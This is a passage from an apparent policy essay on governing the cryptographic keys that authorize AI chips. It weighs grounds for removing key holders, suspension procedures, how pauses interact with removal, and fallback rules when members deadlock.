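A key holder should know in advance what it can be removed for. Published grounds might include a copied key, a signature missing from the public log, a hidden change of control, or signing during a pause that the body had agreed to. But a careful cheat could stay just inside these rules. Google dropped Entrust over a pattern of failures that a short list of forbidden acts might not have covered. A general ground such as "repeated failure to correct known faults" would help, but it would also give a hostile majority more room to invent a case for removal.

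Refusing to sign is the hardest case because, under Buterin's rule, a body calls a pause by refusing. If the other two bodies could remove it for that, the pause would last only until the removal procedure ended, and a body that saw a danger before the others could be removed for acting on it.

On the other hand, a body that no one can remove for refusing to sign could threaten to shut down the world's AI chips unless its demands are met. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous version, in which a state secretly finds a way round the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. Its rivals' chips shut down while its own keep running. The case they give for accepting a veto is that AI development could affect all of humanity and should perhaps go ahead only if every major party consents. They think a veto would be more practical if it covered chips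 used for AI research but not those running existing services.

A compromise would be to require a body that wanted a pause to sign a public statement each week that it was declining to authorize the chips, with its reasons if it could give them. The signature would prove that the body still controlled its key. Silence for several weeks would be a ground for replacement, since the body might have lost its key or ceased to exist. Signed refusal could become a ground only after two years, the longest pause that Buterin has in mind.

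Two years is a long time to wait if the refusal is blackmail. The other bodies could shorten the wait by proving one of the ordinary grounds for removal, such as secret tampering with the refuser's own chips, but without proof they would have to negotiate. That is a serious drawback, though a shorter limit would make it easier for them to wait out a justified pause.

### Suspend first, decide later

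A stolen key needs a response within hours, but judging a key holder's honesty fairly may take months, so the scheme could separate suspension from permanent removal. For example, five of nine key holders could suspend a member for eight weeks, while permanent removal would require six votes or a decision by the treaty body. A reserve would sign during the suspension. Like a chip authorization, the suspension would expire unless somebody renewed it.

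Some cases would need almost no investigation. For example, if a researcher has provably cracked a key, as Wayne did with eMudhra's, the chips should reject that key permanently. Whether the body should keep its seat and use a new key can be decided later, at the hearing.

Even a short suspension could defeat a pause. If the other key holders suspended the body that was refusing to sign, a more compliant reserve could keep the chips running for eight weeks, long enough to finish a dangerous training run. If the suspended body had already announced a pause, its seat should therefore stay empty and the chips should stay off. A dishonest body could exploit this rule by announcing a pause as soon as it expected an investigation. At worst, the world would lose eight weeks of AI computing, which would be very expensive but recoverable.

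The hearing should normally come after the suspension, because advance warning would give a thief time to use the key. It should also have a deadline, so that the key holder could not bargain for months as Symantec did. Some of the evidence might be secret. For example, an intelligence agency might know that someone had copied a key but refuse to reveal how it knew. The panel could examine such evidence in private, but the public and the removed key holder would then have to trust its judgment.

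Someone must also decide what happens if the panel reaches no decision by the deadline. The suspended body's friends have a reason to stall if it returns automatically, and its accusers have a reason to stall if it loses its seat automatically. For alleged dishonesty, automatic return seems better, provided that the body creates a new key first, because the accusers should have to prove their case.

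### If nobody agrees on a replacement

The members may agree that a key holder should be removed but not on who should replace it. Stopping the chips until they agreed would put pressure on everyone to settle, but a member that wanted the chips off could keep them off by objecting to every candidate. If the chips kept running with a smaller group of key holders, the members who benefited from the vacancy would have no reason to fill it.

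A similar problem arises when states can't agree on new chip rules. Aarne and Petrie propose a basic arrangement in which each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, unless a majority extends it. They considered letting a single approver extend the rules, which would prevent a shutdown. But after all the approvers had signed stricter rules, one of them could secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Those chips couldn't detect that newer rules existed. An approver could do the same with an old list of signers, so an extension should need several signatures and an entry in the public log.

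The safest default is probably to fill a vacant seat with the next body on the reserve list. But a temporary signer may suit some members so well that they block every permanent candidate. Rotating the reserves every few months would weaken the incentive to block, but it would also mean more list changes and more chances for an update to fail.

If the reserves ran out as well, the chips could fall back on what Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset. The chips would still run small jobs, and perhaps AI models that the approvers had already judged safe, but not large training runs. A deadlock would then interrupt frontier research without switching off hospitals' or banks' AI services. Aarne and Petrie expect the ruleset to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology. Until it works, a scheme would need at least two reserves, so that removing one key holder didn't use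 up the only replacement.
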